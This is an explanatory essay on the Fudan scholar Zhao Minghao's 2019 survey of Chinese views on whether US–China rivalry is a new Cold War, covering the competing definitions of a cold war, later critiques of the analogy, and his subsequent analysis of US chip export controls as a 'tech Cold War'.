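# Zhao Minghao on whether US–China competition is a new Cold War

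## Who Zhao Minghao is and what the Cold War question asks

Zhao Minghao is a professor at Fudan University's Institute of International Studies in Shanghai, where he works on China's relations with the United States. In 2019 he published an English-language survey of Chinese scholars' views on the rivalry between the two countries and on whether a new Cold War was inevitable. People who speak of a "new Cold War" mean that the rivalry has become, or is becoming, a lasting confrontation like the one between the United States and the Soviet Union after 1945. American officials, historians and policy analysts were already arguing over that claim in 2018. They disagreed about China, and a good part of the dispute came from their different ideas of what a cold war is.

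### Zhao's career and standing

Zhao earned degrees in art studies and diplomatic history at Peking University, as well as a doctorate in international relations. He then worked at the China Center for Contemporary World Studies, the in-house think tank of the Communist Party's International Department, which handles relations with foreign political parties. He was a research fellow there by 2013, according to the Policy Center for the New South's *Minghao Zhao*, and rose to deputy director for strategic studies before he left for Fudan in 2019. At Fudan he is also deputy director of the Center for American Studies. He holds fellowships in Beijing at Peking University's Institute of International and Strategic Studies and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy.

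The subtitle of his first book, *Strategic Restraint* (2016), is a question about whether a new type of Sino-US relationship is possible. The wording echoes a slogan that the Chinese government was then promoting for relations between major powers. A later book deals with the American response to the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of building and financing infrastructure abroad. He also translated into Chinese *Liberal Leviathan*, the American political scientist John Ikenberry's study of the US-led order. The publication list in Fudan University's *ZHAO Minghao* (2014), a staff page with much later additions, includes many articles that explain American debates to Chinese readers, such as one from 2012 on how Americans had argued about grand strategy since the September 11 attacks. The 2019 survey instead explained a Chinese debate to foreigners.

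The Chinese government frequently consults Zhao, and his policy reports have informed the country's top leadership, according to Peking University's *Resident Fellows*. Tsinghua University's site has the same sentence. Fudan University says that the readers of his reports have included members of the Politburo Standing Committee, the innermost circle of party leaders, and that he has briefed officials of the Foreign Ministry and the economic planning agency. Several ministries, the Chinese military's Academy of Military Sciences and Japan's Sumitomo Foundation have paid for his research.

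Academics commonly supply such biographies themselves, and the identical wording at Peking and Tsinghua suggests that both pages use the same source text, so they do not corroborate each other. Neither they nor Fudan's page names a report or a decision that a report changed. Taken at face value, the three pages show that Zhao has access to officials, but officials can consult a scholar and ignore his advice. His listed posts give him no authority to announce or explain policy on the government's behalf, so his views on what Washington wants or what Beijing should do are his own.

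He does have official ties, though. He spent years inside a party body, and his institute at Fudan is an official research partner of the Foreign Ministry for 2025 to 2027. A scholar in that position is unlikely to publish anything the leadership would find intolerable, so his articles are decent evidence of which opinions are respectable in Chinese policy circles, but much weaker evidence of what the leadership has decided. He also takes part in unofficial talks where Chinese and American experts learn each other's views. He has attended a China–US dialogue on AI, and in May 2025 he spent nine days in the United States at meetings that included one on US–China relations, according to Fudan University's *Prof. Zhao Minghao Visits the U.S. for Academic Exchange* (2025).

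### What made the Cold War distinct

The historian Odd Arne Westad, in *Has a New Cold War Really Begun?*, described the original Cold War as a global system with two centres, Washington and Moscow. It influenced most of what happened between states, though it did not determine all of it. Each superpower led a bloc of allies, and countries that refused to join either bloc called themselves non-aligned, a name that made sense only because the blocs existed. The conflict rested on an ideological contest between capitalism and socialism that was older than the Cold War itself. Neither side could imagine a lasting compromise, and both expected one system to defeat the other.

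The two blocs also had largely separate economies. The Soviet Union bought a great deal of American grain in the 1970s, but neither economy depended on the other. The policy analysts Tiffany Ma and Brian O'Keefe overstated this separation when they wrote in 2018 that the superpowers "did not trade". Each side also accumulated enough nuclear weapons to destroy its opponent, even if that meant, in Westad's words, "devastating half the world". Since a direct war could end that way, much of the fighting took place in proxy wars, where the superpowers armed or backed opposing sides. The London Review of Books' *The Cold War*, a review of Westad's history of the period, contrasts the nuclear stalemate in Europe with the hot wars in East and South-East Asia and other parts of the Third World.

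The five features of the Cold War are two blocs, opposed ideologies, separate economies, nuclear confrontation and proxy wars. Whether US–China competition is a new Cold War depends on how many of them a definition requires.

Ma and O'Keefe set four demanding tests for a cold war. Power would have to be concentrated in two roughly equal poles, with other states drawn to one or the other. The two camps would have to be essentially disconnected from each other. Their policies would have to be zero-sum on every issue of mutual concern. And each side would have to watch the military balance so nervously that signs of an arms race appeared. The United States and China did badly on all four in 2018. However, the third test is so strict that the original Cold War might not pass it, since Washington and Moscow signed arms control treaties and cooperated to eradicate smallpox.

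At a security conference in Aspen in July 2018, Michael Collins, a senior CIA official for East Asia, said that China was waging a cold war against the United States "by definition", though not one like the first. According to CNN (2018), he defined a cold war as a country's use of every avenue of power, legal and illegal, economic and military, to undermine its rival's standing without resorting to conflict. He added that the Chinese did not want conflict. His definition does not require blocs, separate economies or proxy wars. China easily meets it, but so would many rivalries that nobody has called cold wars, which makes the label far less informative than it sounds.

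### The American policy turn of 2017 and 2018

A change in American policy set off the argument. For about two decades, American governments had assumed that trade and membership of international institutions would turn rivals into partners. The Trump administration declared that assumption mostly false in the White House's *National Security Strategy of the United States of America*, published in December 2017. It named China and Russia as powers that challenged American influence and sought to erode American security and prosperity. It also called China a "revisionist power", meaning one that wants to change the existing order, and accused it of trying to displace the United States in the Indo-Pacific. The adversarial tone surprised many observers, according to World Politics Review's *Trump's National Security Strategy Ratchets Up U.S. Competition With China*.

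The Department of Defense published its *Summary of the 2018 National Defense Strategy* (2018) a month later. It put "inter-state strategic competition" ahead of terrorism, which had dominated American security policy for sixteen years. It called China a strategic competitor that sought hegemony in the Indo-Pacific in the near term and global pre-eminence later.

Strategic competition is long-term rivalry between major powers over wealth, security, technology and influence, short of war. The term is broader than "cold war", since most strategic competitions are not cold wars. Sheryn Lee, a security scholar at Macquarie University in Australia, called the Cold War an extreme form of strategic competition. The American documents could be read as describing a milder form. The White House wrote that competition does not always mean hostility, and the Pentagon said its most far-reaching aim was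 a military relationship with China based on transparency and non-aggression. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon official who briefed reporters on the strategy, denied that it was one of confrontation (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 2018).

In the spring of 2018, the Trump administration was planning tariffs on up to $60 billion of Chinese imports in response to what it considered intellectual property theft and unfair trade practices. By July, the dispute had spread to another $200 billion of Chinese exports, and China's Ministry of Commerce was seeking a remedy at the World Trade Organization, according to UPI (2018). Total trade in goods between the two countries was about $636 billion in 2017.

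The turn was more gradual than it looked. In *America vs. Russia and China*, published in The National Interest, Michael Lind pointed out that Barack Obama's administration had already brought fourteen trade cases against China at the World Trade Organization and had promoted its proposed Pacific trade agreement as a way to stop China from writing the rules. Trump's officials changed the stated premise by no longer presenting rivalry as a problem that engagement would eventually solve.

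### The American debate of 2018

In May 2018 the *Texas National Security Review* published a roundtable titled *Are the United States and China in a New Cold War?* (Rehman, Auslin and colleagues, 2018), and most of the contributors answered no.

Michael Auslin of the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, cited the expected facts: China had no bloc of allied communist states, was not trying to destroy capitalism, and had some 330,000 students at American universities. He also argued, more debatably, that a cold war exists only if both sides acknowledge it. Two months later, Collins charged that China was already waging one, whatever Americans called it. Auslin's main worry was that adopting the label would lead Washington to try to organise Asian countries into a bloc against China. He thought the attempt would fail because those countries did not want to choose sides,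 and that relations with Beijing would deteriorate dangerously in the meantime.

Elsa Kania, then at the Center for a New American Security in Washington, rejected the label "new Cold War" even though she considered China a far more formidable rival than the Soviet Union had been. She argued that containment, the policy of limiting Soviet power, had worked against the Soviet Union but would not work against China. The Soviet Union had been outside the world economy, whereas China's influence came mainly through trade and investment. Her essay is useful because it shows that rejecting the label does not have to mean being less worried about China.

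Kori Schake of the International Institute for Strategic Studies in London partly disagreed. She saw a resemblance to the mid-1950s, when Americans also doubted their economic system and the CIA expected the Soviet economy to overtake America's. She conceded that China had almost no allies and depended on foreign markets in a way the Soviet Union never had. But she thought the comparison gave a sense of proportion, and that identifying China as an adversary would clarify American strategy. Rehman, who introduced the roundtable, took her point seriously but warned that the analogy could also suit Beijing, since it implied that two powers alone should settle Asia's future.

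Lind accepted the label and wrote of "Cold War II". He saw the first Cold War as a world war fought by indirect means, such as arms races, proxy wars and economic warfare, because direct fighting had become too destructive. He thought rival alliances and trade blocs were enough to make a second one. He blamed it mainly on an American bid for global dominance after 1989, to which China and Russia had reacted. He rejected the idea that it was a struggle between democracy and authoritarianism, since American allies included Egypt and Saudi Arabia. Westad also thought that ideology no longer drove world politics, but he concluded that the term "Cold War" did not fit, because his definition, unlike Lind's, required an ideological contest.

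The term "Cold War" also had a political history in China. As Kania noted, Beijing had long accused the United States of a "Cold War mentality", so a Chinese author who took up the question was writing about a complaint his own government often made.

Economic interdependence was the best argument against the label in 2018, but it is also the feature of the relationship that governments can most easily change. Kania warned that an attempt at decoupling, the deliberate reduction of economic and technological ties between the two countries, could badly damage the United States and disrupt the rest of the world. If it happened anyway, one of the clearest differences from the Soviet case would shrink. Some ties have already weakened. *Can science bridge the US-China trust gap?* (Chen, 2026) reports that the number of Chinese students in the United States fell from a peak of 372,532 in 2019–20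 to 265,919 in 2024–25. That is still far more than the Soviet Union ever sent. In *Have we commenced a new Cold War with China?* (2024), a Japan Times columnist still described the debate as ferocious, with most participants finding the analogy inexact.

### Rising powers and the causes of rivalry

The Thucydides trap is the idea that when a rising power threatens to displace a leading one, the resulting fear and ambition make war likely. The American political scientist Graham Allison popularised the phrase. It is named after the Greek historian Thucydides, who traced the war between Athens and Sparta to the growth of Athenian power and the fear this caused in Sparta. Lee thought the debate about a new Cold War drew on the same worry, since history offers few peaceful transfers of power from one leading state to another. The American foreign policy specialists Steinberg and O'Hanlon see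 powerful domestic and military pressures between the United States and China, but do not treat conflict as inevitable.

Chinese writers more often speak of structural contradictions (*jiegouxing maodun*). *Maodun* is the ordinary Chinese word for a contradiction, but in political writing it means a conflict of interests more than a logical inconsistency. Contradictions are structural when they arise from the positions of a dominant and a rising power, whoever governs them. On this view, a friendlier American president might change the tone of relations but could not remove the cause of the conflict.

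In a Peking University briefing of December 2021, *中美关系进入战略相持期* ("China–US relations enter a period of strategic stalemate"), Zhao (2021) expected China's power to keep growing until 2035, barring a major conflict, and American anxiety about being overtaken to grow with it. Disputes over the economy, technology, security and ideology would then intensify. He predicted "selective decoupling" in trade, industry and investment, and thought Washington would keep reducing its dependence on China whichever party was in power.

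The Thucydides trap adds a forecast of war to this diagnosis, but Zhao did not make that forecast. He did not rule out a military clash in the next ten to fifteen years, but he advised China to control the risks and avoid a showdown to gain more time and room for its development. That advice would make little sense if he thought war was certain.

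## The 2019 survey of Chinese views

Chinese scholars had been discussing the rivalry for a decade, mostly in Chinese. Zhao summarised their writing in *Is a New Cold War Inevitable?* (2019), published in the *Chinese Journal of International Politics*, which is linked to Tsinghua University. He found that most of them considered strategic competition with the United States inevitable, but not a new Cold War. The article mainly reports other people's opinions, but Zhao had also taken part in the debate. He cites four of his own articles, sometimes referring to himself in the third person.

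### Three waves of debate

Zhao used papers from leading Chinese academic journals and opinion pieces by scholars and "policy elites", a group that includes former diplomats and a senior colonel. He divided the debate into three waves.

The first wave followed the 2008 financial crisis, which Chinese writers thought had damaged the American economy and the appeal of the American model. Tao Wenzhao of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research institution, wrote in 2009 that the crisis was gradually forcing the United States to treat China as an equal. In 2010 Yuan Peng, of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations in Beijing, warned of a possible new Cold War and expected US–China relations to change from those between a superpower and a major power to those between "No.1" and "No.2".

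The second wave began in 2010 and 2011, when the Obama administration announced its "pivot to Asia", a shift of diplomatic and military attention to the region. Disputes in the South China Sea also intensified. China overtook Japan as the world's second-largest economy in the same years, which made Chinese analysts more worried about the American reaction. The third wave came with Trump, and especially with the National Security Strategy of December 2017.

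On this account, Chinese scholars saw the rivalry coming long before Trump took office. But Da Wei (2018), a professor at the University of International Relations in Beijing, wrote that relations had deteriorated faster and further than almost anyone expected.

### Four explanations of the rivalry

Zhao sorted Chinese explanations of the rivalry into four groups and called the narrowing power gap the most decisive. Yan Xuetong of Tsinghua University argued that structural contradictions between a hegemon and a rising power made competition unavoidable. Wang Jisi of Peking University also referred to structural contradictions but put more weight on psychology. In his view, many Chinese analysts believed that American power had declined, while Americans refused to accept it. Few scholars went as far as the Tsinghua economist Hu Angang, who claimed in 2015 that China's overall national strength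 had already surpassed America's.

Other scholars stressed mutual perceptions. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University thought they had a critical effect on the relationship. Liu Feng of Nankai University argued that the United States overestimated China's capabilities and had lost confidence in itself, so it overreacted in East Asia. His argument leaves more room for relations to improve than Yan's, because governments can correct a misperception more easily than change their relative power.

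A third group emphasised ideology. Ma Zhengang, a former ambassador, blamed an American "Cold War mentality", meaning hostility to China's political system and to Communist Party doctrine. He distinguished this from a "hegemon mindset", the wish to stop any other major country from rising. Zhao Mei of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences feared a new McCarthyism, like the American anti-communist campaign of the 1950s. Zhao Minghao added from his own work that Washington was giving up on engagement partly because it had failed to shape China's modernisation as it wished.

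The last explanation was that the two governments were pursuing incompatible policies. Cui Liru, a former president of Yuan's institute, argued that the pivot had made relations harder because Washington saw itself as the protector of order in Asia and China as its natural challenger. Yuan agreed about the pivot but thought that China's active policy towards its neighbours could also conflict with American interests. Sun Xuefeng of Tsinghua thought the important change was Trump's "America First" doctrine, because it put economic gains ahead of upholding the international order.

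The explanations are compatible, but they don't equally support calling the competition "inevitable". Policies and perceptions can change when a government does. The power gap makes competition inevitable only if China keeps catching up and the United States keeps defending its primacy, and most of the scholars surveyed expected both.

### The arenas of competition and the place of technology

Zhao described three arenas of the rivalry: economics, the Western Pacific and international leadership. He called both economics and the Western Pacific the "focal point" and never ranked them.

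Chinese writers had long described trade as the ballast that kept the relationship steady, but by 2018 many saw it as a source of conflict. Zhang Yuyan, an economist at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, argued that Washington could not contain an economy as large as China's as it had contained the Soviet Union, and was instead attempting "confinement", which meant preventing China from moving up into advanced manufacturing. Chen Dingding of Jinan University attributed decoupling to an American belief that the United States had to reduce economic interdependence to win.

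Zhao treated technology as part of this economic contest, writing that many Chinese analysts considered the trade war "in essence" a technology war. They thought the tariffs were meant to make Western companies stop giving China access to advanced technology. Washington was also tightening export controls, blocking Chinese investment in technology firms, and urging allies not to buy Chinese high-tech products. Zhao cited only a 2018 article by the economist Yu Yongding for the claim about "many" analysts.

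Other papers from 2018 suggest that the idea was common, though usually in a weaker form. Li Wei of Renmin University and Zhang Yuhuan (2018) divided the trade war into tariff, investment and technology wars, and traced all three to competition in high technology and between models of economic development. Wei Zongyou (2018) of Fudan listed the loss of technological superiority as one of four American anxieties, alongside fears about economic influence in Asia, naval power and institutional prestige. These authors treated technology as an important part of the rivalry, but not yet as its core. Zhao did write in his conclusion that competition in economics and technology was becoming more prominent and could fundamentally affect the relationship.

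Zhao mentioned artificial intelligence once, among his proposals for cooperation near the end, when he suggested that the two countries explore ways to deal with its weaponisation. He treated it as a shared danger and did not discuss a race to build better systems.

In the Western Pacific, the main issues were military power and the regional order. Hu Bo of Peking University wrote in 2014 that a new balance had formed near the first island chain, the line of islands off China's coast that includes Taiwan. He expected it to last ten to twenty years, with China having the advantage close to shore and the United States remaining dominant farther out. Zuo Xiying of Renmin University was more worried because he thought Trump's greater willingness to use force could turn a small naval crisis into a larger one.

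Scholars also disagreed about who led the region. Zhou Fangyin, of the Guangdong Institute for International Strategies, described a dual structure in which China was the economic centre and the United States the security centre. Liu Feng rejected this division because he thought economic and security power could not be separated so neatly. Many analysts saw the American Indo-Pacific strategy as a counterweight to the Belt and Road Initiative. Some suspected that Washington wanted to turn the Quad, its grouping with Japan, Australia and India, into an Asian NATO.

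The dispute over international leadership was partly about what China wanted. Zhou argued that Washington mistook China's growing influence for a bid to lead the world. He Kai and Feng Huiyun, by contrast, thought a quest for prestige might be at the core of the rivalry. They wrote that great powers had mostly won prestige through war, but that China could now earn it by organising international cooperation and might eventually persuade the United States to share leadership.

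### Would the rivalry become a new Cold War?

Zhao counted Shi Yinhong of Renmin University and Yan among the relative pessimists. Shi thought that the structural contradictions might deepen and that armed conflict was possible. Yan expected the two governments to compete mainly through economics and an arms race if they managed their ideological rivalry, but he expected proxy wars like those between the United States and the Soviet Union if ideology became central.

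Among the relative optimists, Zhang Zhexin and Li Wei pointed out that the two countries had no territorial dispute and did not threaten each other's existence. They thought peaceful competition was possible on the principle of "live and let live". Ma considered armed conflict practically impossible. Zhu Feng thought the two countries were unlikely to slide into a new Cold War, citing frequent meetings between leaders, better communication and experience in preventing crises.

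Zhao then listed differences between the original Cold War and a new one. He drew them from his own 2018 article on the new Cold War narrative and a short piece by Xue Li, who preferred the term "cold rivalry".

| | US–Soviet Cold War | New Cold War |
|---|---|---|
| Economic ties | Two separate systems without economic links | One international system with mutual dependence |
| Main contest | Military forces | Geo-economic competition |
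| Ideas | Capitalism against communism | Competing development models, with political influence through social media |
| Alignments | Two clear camps | Economic partners can be security rivals |
| What rivals try to control | Territory | Connections in shared spaces such as the internet and outer space |

The first row exaggerates the contrast, since the Soviet Union bought American grain. The list omits nuclear weapons and proxy wars, although Yan's pessimistic scenario depends on proxy wars. It is also inconclusive, since a reader could take it as evidence that US–China rivalry is not a cold war or as a description of a different kind of cold war that is already under way. Zhao called the new Cold War narrative a useful warning, and in his conclusion he wrote only that Chinese scholars "seem less pessimistic" than people who predicted a new Cold War.

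### Proposals for managing the rivalry

Chinese officials and scholars were wary of the "G2", an American idea from 2008 for the two countries to lead jointly, because some suspected a plan to burden China with more international responsibilities. In 2012 Beijing proposed its own formula, a "new type of major power relationship", but the United States did not respond positively. Chinese scholars therefore turned to more limited ways of keeping competition under control.

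Many of the scholars asked China to show restraint. Yuan recommended humility and patience, and Liu Feng advised against expanding Chinese influence too fast. Wang Honggang, also of Yuan's institute, wanted both governments to recognise red lines and compete under transparent rules. Liu Weidong of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences thought rules were a more realistic goal than strategic trust, while other scholars still considered trust essential. Yan proposed "passive cooperation", which meant working together mainly to prevent conflict, because he believed the two countries had more conflicting interests than common ones.

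The economic proposals were meant to avoid decoupling. China would lower barriers to American goods and investment, reform its state-owned enterprises and give private companies more room. The United States would avoid protectionism and accept more Chinese investment. In Asia, the two governments would accept that neither could push the other out and would look for joint projects with third countries. They would also negotiate rules for cyberspace and outer space, where few existed.

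Zhao's own analysis suggests that some of this would be difficult. He wrote that Beijing was unlikely to end its support for state-owned enterprises, which was one of the main American complaints. If the power gap is the chief cause of the rivalry, crisis management and market reforms can make it less dangerous but will not end it. Zhao accepted this and aimed for "competitive co-existence".

### What "most Chinese analysts" rests on

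Zhao did not say which journals he searched for the survey, which years he covered or how he chose articles. He had not counted analysts' views, so when he wrote that "most Chinese analysts" believed something, he was giving an informed specialist's impression.

The dates of his sources are a bigger problem. To show what scholars expected of the future, he cited Shi from 2009, Ma from 2010, Zhu from 2013, and Zhang and Li from 2014. All the optimists he named had written before Trump became president. Yan was the only pessimist whose cited article came after the American policy turn. After presenting Zhu's case, Zhao added that relations remained stable overall despite Trump's tariffs and the tensions over Taiwan, but he gave no source. Hu Ran, Zhao Jianwei and Wang Jisi (2018) were much gloomier, writing that relations had reached a low rarely seen in forty years and that the best available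 outcome was "struggle without rupture" (*dou er bu po*).

More recent articles were available. Yang Jiemian (2018) titled his article *There Will Be No New Cold War*, although he also described American attacks on China on strategic, economic, diplomatic and cultural fronts. Zhao cited a different paper by Yang and did not cite Zhang Tuosheng (2018), a researcher at the Grandview Institution in Beijing, who expected relations to remain basically stable if both sides managed their differences but did not rule out "certain cold war situations". These articles show that some Chinese experts were still optimistic after the events of 2018, so Zhao's conclusion may well have been right, although his footnotes are poor evidence for it.

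Yan also does not fit neatly among the pessimists. In a 2021 essay excerpted by MEMRI (2021), an American media-monitoring institute, he wrote that China was keen to avoid framing its relations with the West as a new Cold War. He thought Chinese leaders feared a backlash if they tried to spread their ideology as the Soviet Union had. If he was right, Beijing was trying to avoid the condition he had said would lead to proxy wars.

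Zhao could reasonably write that "most Chinese analysts" considered competition inevitable. Scholars at many institutions largely agreed on this over several years, even when they disagreed about armed conflict, ideology and the regional order. Zhao had much less support for the claim that most did not expect a new Cold War. Huang Zhong (2022), a lecturer at Guangdong University of Foreign Studies, cited a July 2020 poll of about a hundred Chinese scholars in which 62 per cent said that the United States really was launching a new Cold War against China. The poll does not refute Zhao, because it was taken after the pandemic began and covered American behaviour, not what was inevitable. But it shows how quickly an apparent consensus could change. Wang also sounded more pessimistic by 2021, when he wrote in *The Plot Against China?* that the contest might prove more enduring, wide-ranging and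 intense than any other.

### Scholars' opinions and official language

According to an essay from the Carnegie Endowment (2020), the Chinese government had never officially adopted strategic competition as its policy and still called for "coordination, cooperation, and stability". The scholars in Zhao's survey thus openly described the relationship in terms their government avoided.

In *The New Cold War that Threatens to Turn Hot*, an analysis for the Jamestown Foundation in Washington, Lam (2023) quoted Zhao's article as an example of Beijing's aversion to a Cold War. Lam warned that Chinese leaders changed their wording with the occasion and audience. Xi Jinping told Joe Biden in November 2022 that China did not seek to challenge or replace the United States, but in internal party meetings he repeated the slogan that "the East is rising and the West is declining". Lam expected a new Cold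 War, though one very different from the first.

His warning matters less for the survey as a record of scholarly opinion, because most of Zhao's sources were written in Chinese for Chinese readers, not mainly to reassure foreigners. The survey also partly contradicts the slogan, since Zhao reported that most analysts still saw China as well behind the United States in overall strength.

### Later criticism of the analogy

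Huang thought the whole debate paid too little attention to Cold War history. He argued that scholars compared a few visible features of the two rivalries but rarely asked what had caused the first one. In his view, the Second World War left power vacuums in Europe and Asia that two dominant states could fight over, those states had irreconcilable economic and security interests, and ideology and cultural misunderstanding made each side more hostile.

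Huang found these conditions mostly absent from US–China relations. China had about 350 nuclear warheads in January 2021, against 5,550 for the United States. It spent 1.7 per cent of its economic output on its military in 2020, compared with 13.8 per cent for the Soviet Union around 1950. The economic dispute was about China's right to develop and did not threaten either country's survival. Huang called the relationship a "quasi-Cold War" (*lei lengzhan*), a mixture of competition and cooperation that American Cold War thinking had made more hostile. The military comparison is the part of his case that later events could most easily weaken, because he assumed that China was unlikely to add many warheads in the short term.

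Huang questioned one of the differences on Zhao's list, though he did not mention Zhao. He wrote that economic interdependence had once steadied US–China relations but had since become a major source of disputes, and that some research suggested extensive interdependence made military conflict more likely. Trade ties therefore make the relationship different from the US–Soviet one, but not necessarily safer.

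No analogy is exact, as USIP's *The Perils of a Cold War Analogy for Today's U.S.-China Rivalry* points out, so a list of differences cannot by itself discredit the comparison with the Cold War. The psychological objection is that someone who starts with the Soviet case is likely to notice whatever resembles it and may overlook the real causes of the present rivalry. People may also choose the analogy because it supports a policy they already favour. A 2025 essay in the Hong Kong journal *Twenty-First Century* argued that the popularity of the "new Cold War" label depended on its users' attitudes to US–China relations and had little to do with the history of the Cold War.

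Zhang Jue and Xu Jin (2021) returned to the question in *China–US Strategic Competition and the Descent of a Porous Curtain*, published in the same journal as Zhao's survey. They identified three positions, which were that a new Cold War had begun, that it was approaching, and that it would not happen. They argued that people disagreed because they defined the original Cold War differently, and they chose ideological confrontation and proxy war as its core features. They rejected the label because neither country had started a proxy war and the competition was technological rather than ideological. They proposed "Porous Curtain" instead, because Washington was trying to block China's rise but could not isolate a country so closely tied to the rest of the world.

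Their definition is open to dispute. Huang objected to Yan's very similar definition, arguing that proxy wars were relatively infrequent and that ideological expansion was never the superpowers' only aim. But Zhang and Xu's description of the rivalry differed greatly from the survey's. They treated technology as the main domain of competition, whereas Zhao had discussed it as part of the trade war.

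## How technology moved to the centre in the Biden years

Zhao reached a position close to Zhang and Xu's about two years later. In *US Chip Containment against China from a Geo-Technological Perspective*, Zhao (2023) gave technology its own framework, using semiconductors as the main example. He concluded that technological competition was now the core of America's "strategic containment" of China and would remain so for a long time.

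Two articles from 2021 show Zhao moving towards treating technology as central to the competition. In *The Biden Administration and the Trend of U.S. Strategic Competition with China*, Zhao (2021) expected Joe Biden to compete with China by making the United States more competitive, building an international camp, strengthening deterrence in the Indo-Pacific and provoking ideological confrontation. Technology was not one of the four headings in his abstract, although he mentioned the Endless Frontier Act, a bill to expand American research funding.

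Later that year the *Pacific Journal*, a Chinese academic journal, published an article by him that dealt only with technology. The title described the American approach as "integrated suppression" (*tonghexing yazhi*). In 2023 Zhao cited this article when he argued that Western countries were also competing with China over technical standards, research ethics and the rules for AI.

### The three parts of geotechnology

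Geotechnology is the interaction of technology with geopolitics and major-power competition. Zhao presented it as a companion to geo-economics, which covers how states use trade, finance and supply chains against each other. His version of geotechnology has three parts.

Zhao began by arguing that a country's technological level has a decisive influence on its economic and military strength and also affects its soft power. Governments therefore, he wrote, give technology more weight in security planning and try to depend less on their rivals. As evidence he pointed to two new American posts, a deputy national security adviser for cyber and emerging technology and a State Department envoy for critical and emerging technologies. The posts show that Washington was paying more attention to technology, but Zhao largely assumed that technology decides the balance of power, which the posts can't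 establish.

He then argued that technology companies had become strategic actors. SpaceX's Starlink service and Planet Labs' satellite images affected the fighting in Ukraine, and executives advised the American government through bodies such as the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. Zhao borrowed the word "technopolar" from the political analyst Ian Bremmer, who thinks large technology firms now shape world politics alongside states. A later article, Zhao (2024), *The Technology-Security Complex and US Strategy Toward China*, is about these ties between companies and security agencies.

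The third part is the formation of blocs around technology. Zhao described American-led alliances as "modular" because different groups of countries cooperate on different tasks, such as export controls, investment screening, joint research and technical standards. The Quad and AUKUS, the security partnership of Australia, Britain and the United States, had also taken on work in technology. He used the term "cross-domain competition" for how these arrangements tied technology to supply chains, military security and ideology. One of his examples was the Biden administration's initiative on export controls and human rights, launched under its Summit for Democracy.

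### From Trump to Biden

Zhao used the term "tech Cold War" for American efforts to restrict China's technology. During Trump's first term, Washington blacklisted companies such as Huawei, ZTE and the chipmaker SMIC, and used prosecutions to discourage American universities from working with Chinese partners. Zhao judged that these measures had limited success. In his view, Washington learned from them that it could not hold China back in every field, so it concentrated on the ones it "must contest and must win", which were artificial intelligence, 5G, biotechnology and quantum computing. Winning in any of these fields required a lead in chips.

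Zhao's evidence for this lesson is thin. He cited a *Forbes* column by Arthur Herman from February 2021, four weeks after Biden took office. A column that early can show what one American commentator recommended, but not what the new administration had learned or why it chose its policy.

Zhao has better evidence for a later change. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said in a speech that staying ahead was no longer enough and that the United States had to widen its lead as much as possible. Under the older "sliding scale" approach, Washington had aimed to keep itself and its allies one or two generations ahead in key technologies. Zhao called the speech an important change in strategic thinking and thought it meant the United States might also try to "push back" progress China had already made. This was his own prediction, since a country can widen its lead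 simply by advancing faster, but the export controls of the following month made it more plausible.

Another Chinese scholar, Liu Jin (2024), contrasted the two presidents differently, arguing that Trump had aimed mainly to weaken China, while Biden put more emphasis on strengthening the United States. Liu pointed to a federal research budget of $210 billion for 2024 and to Biden's decision to give his science adviser a seat in the cabinet. Zhao saw domestic investment and restrictions on China as parts of one policy. His description fits the chip controls better, because they deny technology to China and add nothing directly to American research.

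### Why chips, and how Washington justified its policy

The United States already had a large advantage in chips. According to figures Zhao cited, American companies held 47 per cent of the world market in 2020, compared with 19 per cent for South Korea and 5 per cent for mainland China. American firms also dominated chip design, the core intellectual property and key components of manufacturing equipment. China depended on imports for advanced chips, special materials and the machines needed to make its own.

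The American weakness was in chip manufacturing, which companies had gradually moved to Asia. Zhao reported an official American assessment that 90 per cent of the country's advanced chips came from Taiwan. Gina Raimondo, Biden's commerce secretary, feared that an interruption in supply would cause a recession and leave the United States unable to make military equipment. In July 2022 she and the defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, told congressional leaders that China had invested $150 billion in its chip industry since 2014 and would probably have almost a quarter of global production capacity by 2030.

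These are reasons to build factories in America, but not to stop Chinese customers from buying American chips. A ban would make sense only if the sales themselves were dangerous. Sullivan argued that they were, under the slogan "small yard, high fence", meaning tight restrictions on a limited set of technologies. Lin Cheng-yi (2023), a scholar at Academia Sinica in Taiwan, quoted Sullivan's reasoning that the yard had to include the chokepoints of foundational technologies, because America's competitors should not be able to use American and allied technology to undermine American and allied security.

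Zhao mentioned the slogan but left out this argument. To explain the October 2022 controls, he relied on outside experts such as Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, who thought they were meant to hold back China's AI industry and freeze domestic chip development. These experts may be right about the intended effect, but Sullivan presented it as a way to prevent a military danger. Readers need to know this to judge whether the controls were self-defence or an attempt to keep China technologically behind.

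Sullivan's principle does not settle how large the yard should be, because many advanced chips have both civilian and military uses. Some Americans shared Zhao's complaint and thought Biden had gone too far. The Quincy Institute's *Competition Versus Exclusion in U.S.–China Relations* distinguished competition, which keeps countries connected, from exclusion, which tries to cut those connections and leads to conflict when the field is important. It criticised Biden for trying to exclude China from the main growth sectors of the world economy.

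### Internal balancing: subsidies and export controls

In international relations, "internal balancing" usually means that a state builds up its own strength against a rival, while "external balancing" means that it works with allies. Zhao used "internal balancing" more broadly, to include restrictions that Washington imposed on China through US law.

The CHIPS and Science Act, which Biden signed in August 2022, provided $52.7 billion for chip research and manufacturing. A factory for the most advanced chips costs $15 billion to $20 billion, so the subsidies alone could pay for only a few. The government instead planned to cover 5 to 15 per cent of companies' capital spending and hoped to attract $200 billion to $400 billion of private investment. It also limited what subsidised companies could do in China.

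The United States had long accused other countries of distorting markets with industrial policy, and Zhao noted the irony that Republican senators such as Marco Rubio now defended subsidies on the grounds that pure market efficiency could harm national security. Biden also wanted the policy to create well-paid manufacturing jobs, and the government hoped clusters of chip companies would form in several regions, with projects by TSMC in Arizona, Samsung in Texas, Intel in Ohio and Micron in New York. A new national centre would help companies share research facilities, because turning one advanced chip design into a product could cost about $500 million.

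The Biden administration had also added more than 200 Chinese companies and research institutions to the Entity List, which restricts exports to named organisations. The October 2022 controls went beyond individual companies. They covered many more advanced chips and the equipment used to make them, and restricted the help that American citizens and green card holders could give China's chip industry. Zhao wrote that a "silicon curtain" now covered products, equipment, materials and people, and that the tech Cold War had escalated.

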